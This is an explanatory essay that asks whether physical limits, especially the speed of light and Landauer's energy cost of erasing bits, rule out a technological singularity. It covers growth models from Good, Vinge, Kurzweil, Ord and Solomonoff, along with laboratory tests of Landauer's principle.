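# Do the laws of physics rule out a technological singularity, and could new physics change the answer?

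## The dispute and the physics behind it

A technological singularity is a period in which technology, usually driven by machines that improve themselves, advances so fast that earlier trends and forecasts fail. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an early version of the idea, which he called an intelligence explosion. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Some critics think physics prevents this process from going as far as its proponents suppose, because computers are physical objects, and physical limits restrict how fast they can work and how much information they can store. Others reply that our knowledge of physics is incomplete, and that machines far more intelligent than people may find ways around limits that seem firm today.

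Tipler and Kurzweil (2006) published an exchange on this point in *The Physics of Immortality, Threats to Terran Society, & Self-Replicating Nanotechnology*. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, had lectured at a workshop on nanotechnology on 20 July 2005, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known popular writer on the singularity, questioned him about the speed of light. Kurzweil had estimated that all the matter in the universe could support 10^90 calculations per second, but someone would first have to reach that matter. He said converting the universe into thinking matter would take billions of years if nothing can travel faster than light, but perhaps only a few centuries if something can.

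Kurzweil offered two ways around the speed-of-light limit. A signal sent through a wormhole, a tunnel joining distant regions of space, could arrive before light that had travelled outside it. He also cited a disputed measurement which suggested that the speed of light had shifted by 4.5 parts in 10^8 over two billion years. Kurzweil reasoned that some condition must have caused any such shift, and that engineers might learn to reproduce and amplify that condition. In an essay for Edge, an online magazine, he compared this to aviation, which turned a slight pressure difference over a curved surface into flight. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because aircraft designers exploited mechanics that physicists had already established, whereas nobody had confirmed the change in the speed of light.

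Tipler answered, as Tipler and Kurzweil record it, that both suggestions contradict the laws of physics as now understood, and that the people behind them know they are inventing new laws. He preferred a way around the barrier that was consistent with relativity. Distances shrink in a collapsing universe, so he argued that signals moving at light speed could cross it infinitely many times before the end, in a finite time as measured by clocks inside it. The actual universe is expanding, so someone would first have to reverse the expansion. Kurzweil objected that recent papers found wormholes consistent with known physics. Tipler replied that a theorem some forty years old showed otherwise, and credited it to "Bob Garrosh", as the transcript spells the name, probably the relativist Robert Geroch. The two men therefore disagreed about what established theory already permits, as well as about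 whether new theory might permit more.

Tipler (2012) argued in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* that the known laws of physics make the singularity certain. Sceptics also rely on the known laws but draw the opposite conclusion.

### The argument from physics

Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A technological singularity needs a long run of improvement, in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one.
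2. More capable machines need more computing power and more memory.
3. Computing is a physical process: it takes energy, matter, space and time.
4. The laws of physics put a finite maximum on what a given amount of energy, matter and space can compute.
5. The energy and matter within reach are finite too, and nobody can fetch more faster than light travels.
6. So capability must level off, and a technological singularity cannot happen.

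The argument is that computing power can keep growing for a while, but physical limits will eventually stop it. Transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms. After that, engineers can still cut the energy that each step of a calculation needs, but only down to some minimum. Further growth then takes more energy, first from the sunlight that reaches the Earth and later from the whole output of the Sun. The next sources are other stars, which are years away even at the speed of light.

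Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot and later turned to brain research, argued that exponential growth needs exponentially growing resources, which always run out. He said a computer that designed faster computers would speed things up for a time and then hit the limits on size and speed. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies on a web forum, reproduces his argument. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) expect a limit much sooner. They argue that if computation keeps growing exponentially, the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades will be thermodynamics and the Earth's finite capacity to absorb heat, ahead of data or capital.

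Premises 3 to 5 are hard to dispute, and most people who take superintelligence seriously accept them. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind accept that a superintelligence would certainly be subject to physical limits, but they also think nobody can rule out continued acceleration over the coming years. These positions are compatible, which suggests that the argument is missing a step between premise 5 and the conclusion.

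One gap in the argument is that it doesn't establish how high the physical limits are. According to the reply to Hawkins in the forum collection, such limits exist but easily leave room for enough intelligence to transform the solar system. A commenter on *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a sceptical forum essay, similarly argued that, with humanity near the bottom of the curve, growth that eventually levels off would still be a singularity from where people now stand. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone working on such models expects capability to reach infinity. Whether premise 6 follows therefore depends on whether "singularity" means infinite capability or very large but finite growth.

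Premise 2 also contains a hidden assumption about how much capability extra computation adds. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) makes this assumption explicit for a finite-time singularity, meaning growth that reaches infinity at a definite date in a mathematical model. Let I stand for a machine's capability, and suppose that limits on power and cooling cap the rate at which it can process information. The speed of improvement is then at most that capped rate multiplied by a factor Φ(I), which measures how much existing capability helps to produce more. If Φ(I) grows no faster than in proportion to I, capability can grow exponentially at most, so a finite-time singularity is impossible under any allowed use of power and cooling. If Φ(I) grows faster than that, say as the square of I, the proof no longer applies, and the growth equation by itself permits a runaway even at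 constant power, though a limit on memory could still stop it. A cap on power therefore rules out a finite-time singularity only when combined with a premise about returns to intelligence, which no law of physics supplies.

### The physical terms

Energy is the capacity to do work, such as lifting a weight, warming a room or switching a transistor. Physicists measure it in joules. Raising an apple by a metre takes about one joule, and a machine that uses one joule every second draws one watt. Energy is conserved, which means that it can change form, as when a torch turns the chemical energy of a battery into light and heat, but the total stays the same. A computer needs a supply of energy to run, and practically all of that energy leaves it as heat.

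Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a thing's atoms would look the same from outside. Strictly, it is proportional to the logarithm of that number. A drop of ink spreads through a glass of water because there are far more arrangements in which the ink is spread out than in which it stays together, and nobody sees it gather again. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, apart from tiny fluctuations. This is why heat flows unaided from hot things to cold ones, and why energy that has become lukewarm heat is of little further use.

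A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Thirty-three bits are enough to pick out any one of the roughly eight billion people alive, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. An operation is a single elementary step on bits, such as taking two of them and returning a 1 only if both are 1. A real machine represents each bit by a physical state, such as an electric charge or the direction of a tiny magnet, so bits are subject to the laws of energy and entropy. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) lists three constraints that result: a minimum energy needed to handle a bit, a maximum rate at which a channel can carry bits reliably, and a maximum amount of information in any bounded region.

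Because the numbers are so large, physicists compare them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. Genewein and colleagues use the unit for the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. If that rate lasted a decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion, so even a limit that far above today's level could be reached in ten years.

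Light in empty space travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, and in special relativity no signal travels faster. If one did, some observers moving relative to the sender would find that it arrived before it left. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so signal delays between parts of a large computer limit how fast it can work as a whole. A message takes on the order of 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Very distant galaxies recede from each other faster than light because the space between them expands, but Kurzweil acknowledged in 2005 that this does not help in sending information. A civilisation that spreads outward at nearly the speed of light fills a sphere whose volume increases as the cube of time, which is why Ord describes expansion beyond the solar system as slow and cubic. Any steady exponential growth would eventually outpace this expansion.

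### The reply and the answer to it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, gave the boldest version of the reply in an October 1997 email, *Re: Constraints on the "singularity"* (Yudkowsky, 1997). Ramez Naam had suggested that the deepest known physics should yield some numerical bounds on superintelligences, even if they were incomprehensible. Yudkowsky rejected every bound, and when he used the phrase "theoretical maximum" himself, he asked, "Whose theory?" He argued that a given volume could hold any amount of computing power if negative matter cancelled the mass. The whole universe could perform infinite computation, perhaps by exploiting the endless decimals of real numbers. An Earth-born power could spread through it instantly, he said, because general relativity makes the speed of light arbitrary.

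The specific answers have not held up. Nobody has observed negative matter. Endless decimals don't help if a bounded region can hold only finitely many bits. In general relativity, the speed assigned to light depends on the choice of coordinates, but no signal can outrun a light ray that starts beside it. The question at the end is still fair. A limit derived from a theory can be wrong if the theory is wrong, and current theory is certainly incomplete, since physicists have no accepted account that joins quantum mechanics to gravity.

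Although known physics is incomplete, a new theory has to reproduce the successful results of the old one wherever physicists have tested them. This is the correspondence requirement. Relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, but at everyday speeds it had to give the same predictions to many decimal places, because existing measurements already supported them. Carroll (2021) uses the name Core Theory for the known particles and forces together with gravity in its ordinary, weak form, and notes that experiments have tested it at all the energies relevant to everyday life, including biology, chemistry and technology. He concludes that there is reason to think the laws underlying everyday phenomena are completely known. Physicists may find new particles, but these won't change how a battery or a chip works.

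This seems right for machines made of atoms and running under roughly Earth-like conditions. The argument is weaker for a machine compressed almost to the density of a black hole, or for a plan to steer the expansion of the universe, because there are few or no tests under those conditions. The correspondence requirement preserves a limit only within the range of existing measurements, and applying the limit beyond that range is extrapolation.

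### What a limit can rest on

The reply "physics might change" is also too blunt because physical limits rarely depend on laws alone. A physical limit is a maximum or minimum that follows from a law of physics together with stated assumptions. For example, somebody might claim that a certain car cannot go more than 800 kilometres on a full tank. The claim rests partly on a general law, that the engine can't deliver more energy than the fuel contains. It also rests on a measured quantity, the energy released by burning a litre of petrol, and on design assumptions, such as that the car runs on petrol alone.

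The first part is wrong only if the conservation of energy is wrong, and a large share of physics would be wrong with it. A corrected measurement could change the second part, though probably only a little. The third part stops being true once a mechanic fits a battery and a charging socket, which requires no new science.

Published limits on AI mix the three in the same way. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) describes a "Kelvin limit", the point at which waste heat from human energy use raises the Earth's surface to 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water. The paper treats it as a hard limit that no gain in efficiency can bypass. Taken apart, it looks like this:

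| Premise | Kind | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| All energy used ends as heat, and the Earth can shed that heat only by radiating it into space | General law | A failure of energy conservation or of the second law |
| The Earth reflects about 30% of incoming sunlight and absorbs the rest | Measured quantity | A better measurement, or a real change in clouds and ice |
| The energy comes from sources on Earth, such as fusion or fossil fuels, and people use it there | Design assumption | Computers in space that radiate their heat elsewhere |

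The first row is about as well established as anything in science. The third row is a choice, and a civilisation whose planet was warming would have strong reasons to choose differently. The Kelvin limit therefore tightly constrains growth in energy use on Earth but barely constrains growth in general.

Kurzweil's two proposals can be sorted the same way. Engineering a change in the speed of light would mean adjusting a measured quantity long taken to be constant. A wormhole would preserve the local rule that no signal overtakes light travelling alongside it, but not the assumption that a message must cross all the ordinary space in between. The proposals need different discoveries, and evidence for one would not support the other.

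To judge the dispute, we first need to know exactly which singularity a proponent means. We can then calculate the physical limits, starting with energy, then speed, memory and communication, and measure how far today's machines fall below them. Next, we can assess the case for new physics by looking at what past revisions of physics kept and changed, then testing current proposals against existing measurements. It makes sense to ask how likely it is that some unknown law removes a limit altogether only after we have done this.

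## Stating which singularity is claimed

People who argue about whether physics forbids "the singularity" often have different events in mind. Some mean a finite-time singularity, in which capability reaches infinity at a definite date. Others mean very fast growth that ends at a high plateau, or a point beyond which nobody can forecast. A limit on computing power could refute the first claim without refuting the other two, so it matters which one a proponent is making.

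### What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil wrote

Good (1966, often cited as 1965) wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He expected this machine to set off an intelligence explosion, and in the passage that Ord quotes, he concluded that human intelligence would be "left far behind". The passage gives no growth rate, date or maximum. A machine would leave people far behind whether it was a thousand or a trillion times more capable than a person, so the explosion Good describes there doesn't have to be infinite and is compatible with a plateau.

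Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was more concerned with prediction. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that people, unlike other animals, can try things out in their heads, thousands of times faster than natural selection tries them out in the world. He expected machines to run such trials much faster still. He called the result a singularity because it is the point at which people must give up their old models and "a new reality rules". He also called it an exponential runaway, but exponential growth stays finite at every date. His text therefore supports the claims that forecasting would fail and that growth would be very fast, but not that anything would become infinite.

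Kurzweil is the author critics most often accuse of believing in infinite growth, but he denied it in print. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He wrote that the growth would look vertical to people without enhanced brains, but that its rate would stay mathematically finite. In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), he added that his singularity "does not achieve infinite levels" of computation, memory or anything else measurable. He also repeated his estimate of 10^90 calculations per second for the whole universe, mentioned theories that might raise it to 10^120, and pointed out that both numbers are finite.

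He allowed one exception, which he admitted was speculative. If a future intelligence could create or colonise other universes, it could eventually exceed any finite level. Even this would not be a finite-time singularity. A savings account that paid 2% a year indefinitely would also exceed any finite sum eventually, but its balance would never become infinite.

Kurzweil also made a version of the forecasting claim. He compared the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, the boundary that light cannot escape from inside, because people today cannot easily see past either. He added that physicists still infer a good deal about the inside of black holes from theory.

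The claim that growth reaches infinity comes mainly from mathematical models. Ord uses "singularity" only for a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, and he expects something to stop the real process before then.

### When growth reaches infinity

Let A stand for a machine's capability. The usual model makes the rate of improvement depend on the capability already reached:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k sets the overall speed, and r sets how strongly capability feeds back into further improvement. Suppose A starts at 1, time is measured in years, and k is 0.1. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, doubling about every seven years forever. If r is 2, A = 1/(1 − 0.1t), so capability reaches 2 after 5 years, 4 after 7.5 years and 8 after 8.75 years, and it passes every finite number before the end of year ten. A also grows without limit in a finite time for any other r above 1, but this takes longer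 when r is close to 1. If r is 1.1, it takes 100 years.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on r, which Ord derives from a model economists use to describe how research produces ideas. Researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output, and output grows as the number of researchers raised to a power λ of at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and a second number, β, measures how quickly. With a fixed human workforce, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, and growth is slower than exponential. But if AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, more efficient AI amounts to more researchers, and r becomes 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. In this version A measures software efficiency, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion, and notes that nobody has yet modelled the intelligence explosion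 itself.

The power law is also only one possible form. For any rule dA/dt = f(A), with f always positive, the time needed for a small gain dA is dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of the infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this integral converges, its value is the time at which capability reaches infinity. Otherwise, capability never becomes infinite. The integral converges to 1/A₀ for f(A) = A², but for f(A) = A it is a logarithm, which grows without bound.

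Ord's most useful example lies between these. If f(A) = A log A, the integral grows as the logarithm of a logarithm, extremely slowly but without bound, so A never becomes infinite at a finite date. A still grows faster than any exponential. Starting from 10, it reaches about 500 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three. After four and a half units it passes 10^90, which was Kurzweil's figure for the whole universe.

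| Rate of growth f(A) | Capability over time | Infinite at a date? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Straight line | No |
| √A | Square of time | No |
| A | Exponential | No |
| A log A | Exponential of an exponential | No |
| A (log A)² | Exponential of 1/(t* − t) | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | Yes |

Kurzweil himself preferred A log A. Ord reports that he defended it in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, partly because it avoids the infinity. Kurzweil found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world", which is nearly the same objection the critics raise.

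Ord thinks A log A growth could arise naturally if A counts AI researchers and each one's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of their number. The range is narrow, since any slightly stronger feedback brings the infinity back. He concedes that duplicated work or scarcer ideas could easily push growth out of it.

So accelerating growth is poor evidence for an approaching infinity. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which eventually outgrows any exponential but is finite at every date. A longer record would not settle the matter, because the integral runs over all levels of capability up to infinity, and any record covers only the levels reached so far.

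### Growth in rounds

In these equations, improvement is continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, somebody has to design and build a better system before it can contribute. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. In AI, each step is the time one system takes to build a better one, which Ord calls the generation time. It may be months or years.

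If the generation time is fixed, capability stays finite at every date, however much each round achieves, because only finitely many rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. Suppose each round takes one year and increases capability A by A². Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. The corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity in one year.

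Ord's theorem covers rounds of any length. Write T_n for the length of round n and ΔA_n for the capability gained in it. Then capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

If the rounds' times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and their finite gains add up to a finite total. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays below a ceiling however many rounds there are. If the times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and capability passes every level by then.

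A strong result on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Suppose that round n takes 1/n years and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2,048 after three rounds, and after the fourth, about two years in, it has 620 digits. But A is still finite at every date, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total. Now suppose that round n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. After a trillion rounds and about 25 years, A has risen by only about 28. But the round times now add up to just over 100 years, and A goes to infinity as that date approaches.

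Doubling time, which forecasters quote much more often, doesn't show this difference. In the example with one-year rounds, the fifth round multiplies capability by 1,807, or about one doubling every 34 days. The doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, but each generation still takes a year, so capability stays finite at every date.

### Solomonoff's example

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, published a simple model of an intelligence explosion in 1985, which Ord retells. Computer speed had been doubling at regular intervals. Solomonoff supposed that AI researchers running on those computers took over the work of improving them. Each doubling of computer speed then makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third half a year, and so on:

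2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and speed becomes infinite at the end of the four years. Both conditions of Ord's theorem hold. Moravec later found that the speed-up needn't be exponential. The rounds still take a finite total time if machines of generation n are n² times as fast as the first, but an infinite time if they are only n times as fast.

Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. Signals take time to cross a machine and factories take time to make chips, so some minimum is very likely, though it may not be a month. The first five rounds still take 46.5 months in total. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but now it takes a month, as does every round after it.

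| Time since the start | Speed with no shortest round | Speed with a shortest round of one month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 6 months | 8 | 8 |
| 3 years 10.5 months | 32 | 32 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 64 |
| 5 years | – | 262,144 |
| 6 years | – | About 1.07 billion |

Speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. From the sixth round on, it doubles once a month, which is very fast but still exponential growth. A minimum round length of a day or a second would also remove the infinity.

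Ord expects a real intelligence explosion to look something like the right-hand column with a ceiling added. Growth would speed up as machines took over the research and rounds grew shorter, continue exponentially once rounds could shrink no further, and then level off. He thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. An AI system can redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but those tools contribute only a small part of its capability, so he expects the gains from these quick redesigns to run out soon.

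### Infinities that come from the scale

Some infinities are harmless because they depend on how people measure. Suppose a system does hour-long tasks and succeeds 90% of the time. It averages about 10 hours between failures. At 99% success the average is 100 hours, at 99.9% it is 1,000 hours, and at 100% it is infinite. The infinity means only that the machine has stopped making mistakes on this kind of task.

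Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates. Ord sees a similar risk with the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it could still be poor at learning on the job or at inventing anything.

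Changing the scale doesn't always remove the infinity, though. If A passes every number by a certain date, so does its logarithm. The infinity disappears only on a scale with a maximum, such as percentages. Operations per second and bits of memory have no such maximum, and they count physical events and states, so an infinity in either would be real. Physical limits on computing apply to exactly these quantities.

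### Deriving a ban on runaway growth from power and bandwidth

Akbar Anbar Jafari and two co-authors tried to get from physical limits to a proof in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. They start with the electrical power of a data centre, subtract what cooling and conversion use up, and divide by the least energy needed to erase one bit. The answer is the largest number of bits the machines can erase per second. The bandwidth of the memory and of the outside connections gives two more maximum rates, and the smallest of the three governs. Multiplying it by the most capability that one processed bit can add gives a cap, φ, on the raw rate of improvement. The growth equation then becomes

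dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ

where I again stands for capability and Φ(I) for the returns to it. From here the argument is the integral test again. If ∫ dI/Φ(I) has no finite value, a constant φ cannot carry capability to infinity by any date. Returns in proportion to I pass, and so do the slightly stronger returns of I log I.

The physics is sound enough, but the proof also depends on assumptions that aren't physics, including the bound on returns and a maximum on the capability gained per processed bit. If better algorithms could keep increasing the capability gained from each bit, φ could rise without limit in a data centre with constant power. The power cap also counts only erased bits, so a machine that computed without erasing would be limited only by the bandwidth caps.

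The total amount of processing must be finite too, which Jafari and his co-authors overlook in one of their case studies. They let capital and computing power go to infinity at a particular date and still conclude that capability stays finite, provided returns are at most proportional. That doesn't follow. If dI/dt = a(t) × I, the logarithm of I rises by the accumulated total of a(t), which in the case study is infinite by that date.

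A further problem is that their capability scale, if taken literally, has a maximum. They measure capability by how close a system's error on a set of benchmark tasks has come to the lowest achievable error, using the logarithm of the ratio between the two. A system with twice the lowest achievable error on every task can therefore gain at most log 2, or about 0.69. Capability could never reach infinity on this scale, with or without a power cap. Their second definition of a singularity, an infinite rate of improvement at a finite level of capability, remains possible.

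Ord's approach needs only a modest premise about time, rather than a detailed account of power and bandwidth. The framework starts from separate updates but then lets the time between them shrink to zero, a condition real machines are unlikely to meet. If every round takes at least some minimum time, however brief, and yields a finite gain, capability cannot reach infinity by any finite date, even if returns grow as the square of capability.

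Jafari and his co-authors also propose checking live data for runaway growth by estimating whether a 1% rise in capability goes with a rise of more than 1% in the rate of improvement. If the statistics fail to show this and the caps hold, they would certify the system as safe from a finite-time singularity. This seems too generous, because noisy data often fail to show an effect that exists. Ord's point about the integral also applies, since returns measured so far don't determine the returns at higher levels.

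### Refuting the infinite claim and stopping there

The finite-time singularity is therefore easy to argue against. Physicists generally take an infinity in a model as a sign that the model is incomplete, and Ord reads the infinities in growth models the same way. The common error is to conclude from this that no explosion of any kind can happen.

Solomonoff's example shows that physical limits may make little difference to people living through the change. Suppose that physics stops computer speed at about a million times its starting value, which is 20 doublings. With no minimum time per doubling, machines reach that speed two minutes before the end of the fourth year. If each doubling takes at least a month, they reach it after five years and six weeks. The speed ceiling and the minimum doubling time each rule out infinite speed in finite time, but together they delay a millionfold increase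 by less than 14 months.

Physical limits are even less of a problem for the forecasting claim, since it doesn't require a high plateau. Ord points out that if AI merely made its own development ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would arrive every year, bringing many of the same dangers. Physics counts against the most extreme form of the claim, that nothing can be known about what comes afterwards, because a limit on what a kilogram of matter can compute, if correct, will hold even for machines that people cannot otherwise imagine. But a forecaster who knows the limit still doesn't know what the machines will do within it.

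To refute the plateau claim, a critic has to show that the ceiling is low or that machines would approach it slowly, and either argument requires a numerical estimate of the room left for growth. Ord's list of possible ceilings includes the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do, a shortage of training data, and defects in the AI system that starts the process. Any of these could stop an intelligence explosion far below the limits set by physics, and new physics would not remove most of them.

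## Calculating the energy cost of computation

The best-known minimum for the energy that computing needs is Landauer's limit, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. Under this limit, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693).

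### Deriving the limit

The usual derivation needs only a two-state memory and the second law of thermodynamics. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, model the memory as a particle in one of two wells separated by a barrier. The left well represents 0 and the right well represents 1. Erasing the bit means putting the particle in the left well, whichever well it started in.

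1. Before the reset, the particle is equally likely to be in either well. A memory with two equally likely states has an entropy of k ln 2.
2. After the reset, the particle can only be in the left well. One possible state means an entropy of k ln 1, which is zero.
3. The memory's entropy has fallen by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2.
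4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. So Q/T is at least k ln 2, and Q is at least kT ln 2.

The reset has to work without a record of which state the bit is in. If a machine already had a record that the bit was a 1, it could move the particle gently to the left and recover almost all the energy it used. But that record would be a second copy of the bit, and clearing it would take kT ln 2 of energy.

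Nothing in the derivation depends on what the memory is made of. The temperature does matter:

| Surroundings | Least heat per erased bit | Most erasures per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Room temperature, 300 K | 2.9 × 10^-21 J | 3.5 × 10^20 |
| Liquid helium, 4.2 K | 4.0 × 10^-23 J | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| Deep space, 2.7 K | 2.6 × 10^-23 J | 3.8 × 10^22 |

Refrigerating a computer does not reduce the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. To pump heat Q out of a computer at temperature T₁ into a room at temperature T₂, a refrigerator needs work of at least Q(T₂ − T₁)/T₁, so the room receives at least Q × T₂/T₁. If Q is kT₁ ln 2, the minimum heat from erasing one bit at T₁, the room receives at least kT₂ ln 2, the same as if the bit were erased at room temperature. Cold surroundings do lower the minimum, but a cold machine in space sheds heat slowly. A radiator at 30 K gives off 10,000 times less heat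 per square metre than one at 300 K. The minimum heat per erasure is only ten times smaller, so a square metre of radiator supports 1,000 times fewer erasures per second.

### Maxwell's demon

Landauer's limit also solved an old puzzle about the second law. In an 1867 letter to the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being, later known as Maxwell's demon, that watches the molecules of a gas in two chambers. The demon opens a trapdoor to let fast molecules into one chamber and slow ones into the other. One chamber warms and the other cools, and the temperature difference could drive an engine, although the demon has done no work on the gas.

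de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves (2025), in *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*, trace the attempts to find the flaw. Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in a box. The demon finds out which half the molecule is in, slides a wall into the middle and lets the molecule push the wall back. Each round turns kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings entirely into work, which the second law forbids for an engine that runs in cycles. Szilard saw that entropy had to rise somewhere in the cycle but did not say at which step. Léon Brillouin thought the cost lay in the measurement.

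Landauer approached the problem from computers and concluded that erasing information is the step that requires energy. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can calculate through steps that lose no information, and argued in 1982 that a demon can, in principle, measure a molecule without doing any work. But each round adds one bit to the demon's memory, and resetting that bit takes kT ln 2 of energy, exactly what the engine gained. According to *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014), Oliver Penrose reached the same answer independently.

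### Erasing a single bit in the laboratory

Nobody tested the limit for about fifty years, partly because 10^-21 joules of heat is hard to detect. Experimenters eventually avoided measuring the heat by recording a particle's path and using the known forces on it to calculate how much heat it gave to its surroundings.

Antoine Bérut and his co-authors published the first such test in 2012, and the 2015 paper gives a fuller account. They trapped a silica bead two micrometres across in water, using a laser beam that jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second. The spots acted as two wells, and at high laser power the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to hop between them by chance. To erase the bit, they lowered the power, moved the water past the bead to push it towards the chosen well, and raised the power again.

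The slower they pushed, the less heat the bead released. In units of kT, the average was roughly 0.69 + 8.15/τ, where τ is the duration of the push in seconds, so a ten-second push released about 1.5 kT. Fitting the value for an infinitely slow push to the data gave 0.72 kT, compared with a predicted 0.693 kT. Landauer's limit applies only to the average. In some runs the bead released less heat than the limit, and in a few it absorbed heat, because random kicks from water molecules happened to carry it the right way.

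The experiment had two weaknesses. The bead sometimes ended in the wrong well, so Bérut and colleagues averaged over the successful runs. They also left out the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, which in theory averages to zero. They could still check the failures against a more general formula. If a reset succeeds with probability p, the least average heat is

kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

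At one setting, about 80% of the resets succeeded, which gives a minimum energy of 0.19 kT. The average over all runs, including the failures, was 0.26 kT.

Jun and colleagues dealt with both weaknesses. Every hundredth of a second, a camera photographed a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across, a computer calculated the force an imaginary double well would exert on it at that position, and electrodes applied the force. A higher barrier stopped the particle from slipping back, so the resets were complete. Extrapolated to infinitely slow operation, the work came to 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. When the team repeated the procedure without tilting the wells, the particle ended up on either side at random and the work fell to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. This control links the work to turning two possible states into one, since moving the barrier alone took almost none.

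These results confirm the predicted average for one bit handled slowly and carefully. They exclude the energy that the camera, laser and computer used, which was far larger. Each experiment tests only one procedure, so the results cannot rule out a more efficient one.

The two wells don't have to be the same size. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an asymmetric bit that took less than kT ln 2 to erase. Moving a particle from a narrow well into a wider one raises its entropy, which offsets part of the entropy decrease from erasure.

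A recent experiment seems to go below the limit even with equal wells. Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, stored a bit in the position of a tiny vibrating cantilever and used a feedback circuit to create the wells. When they slightly delayed the circuit's switching, erasing the bit took 0.78 of Landauer's limit. They do not claim to have broken the second law. To apply the delay, the circuit has to store which well the cantilever came from, and it uses this information to cool the cantilever, much as Maxwell's demon would. With a very long delay, the measured work would fall to zero, but the circuit would then hold the whole bit, and clearing it would take the full kT ln 2.

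### Quantum and superconducting tests

The main quantum test of 2025 was published in *Nature Physics* as *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (Aimet, Tajik and colleagues, 2024). It tested a more general relation between entropy and heat, without erasing a bit. The researchers prepared two clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms that could exchange atoms, cut the link between them, and followed the resulting waves for up to 65 milliseconds. They treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its surroundings. The changes in entropy, energy and correlation agreed with quantum theory. This extends Landauer's principle to many interacting particles, although very little of the change involved heat.

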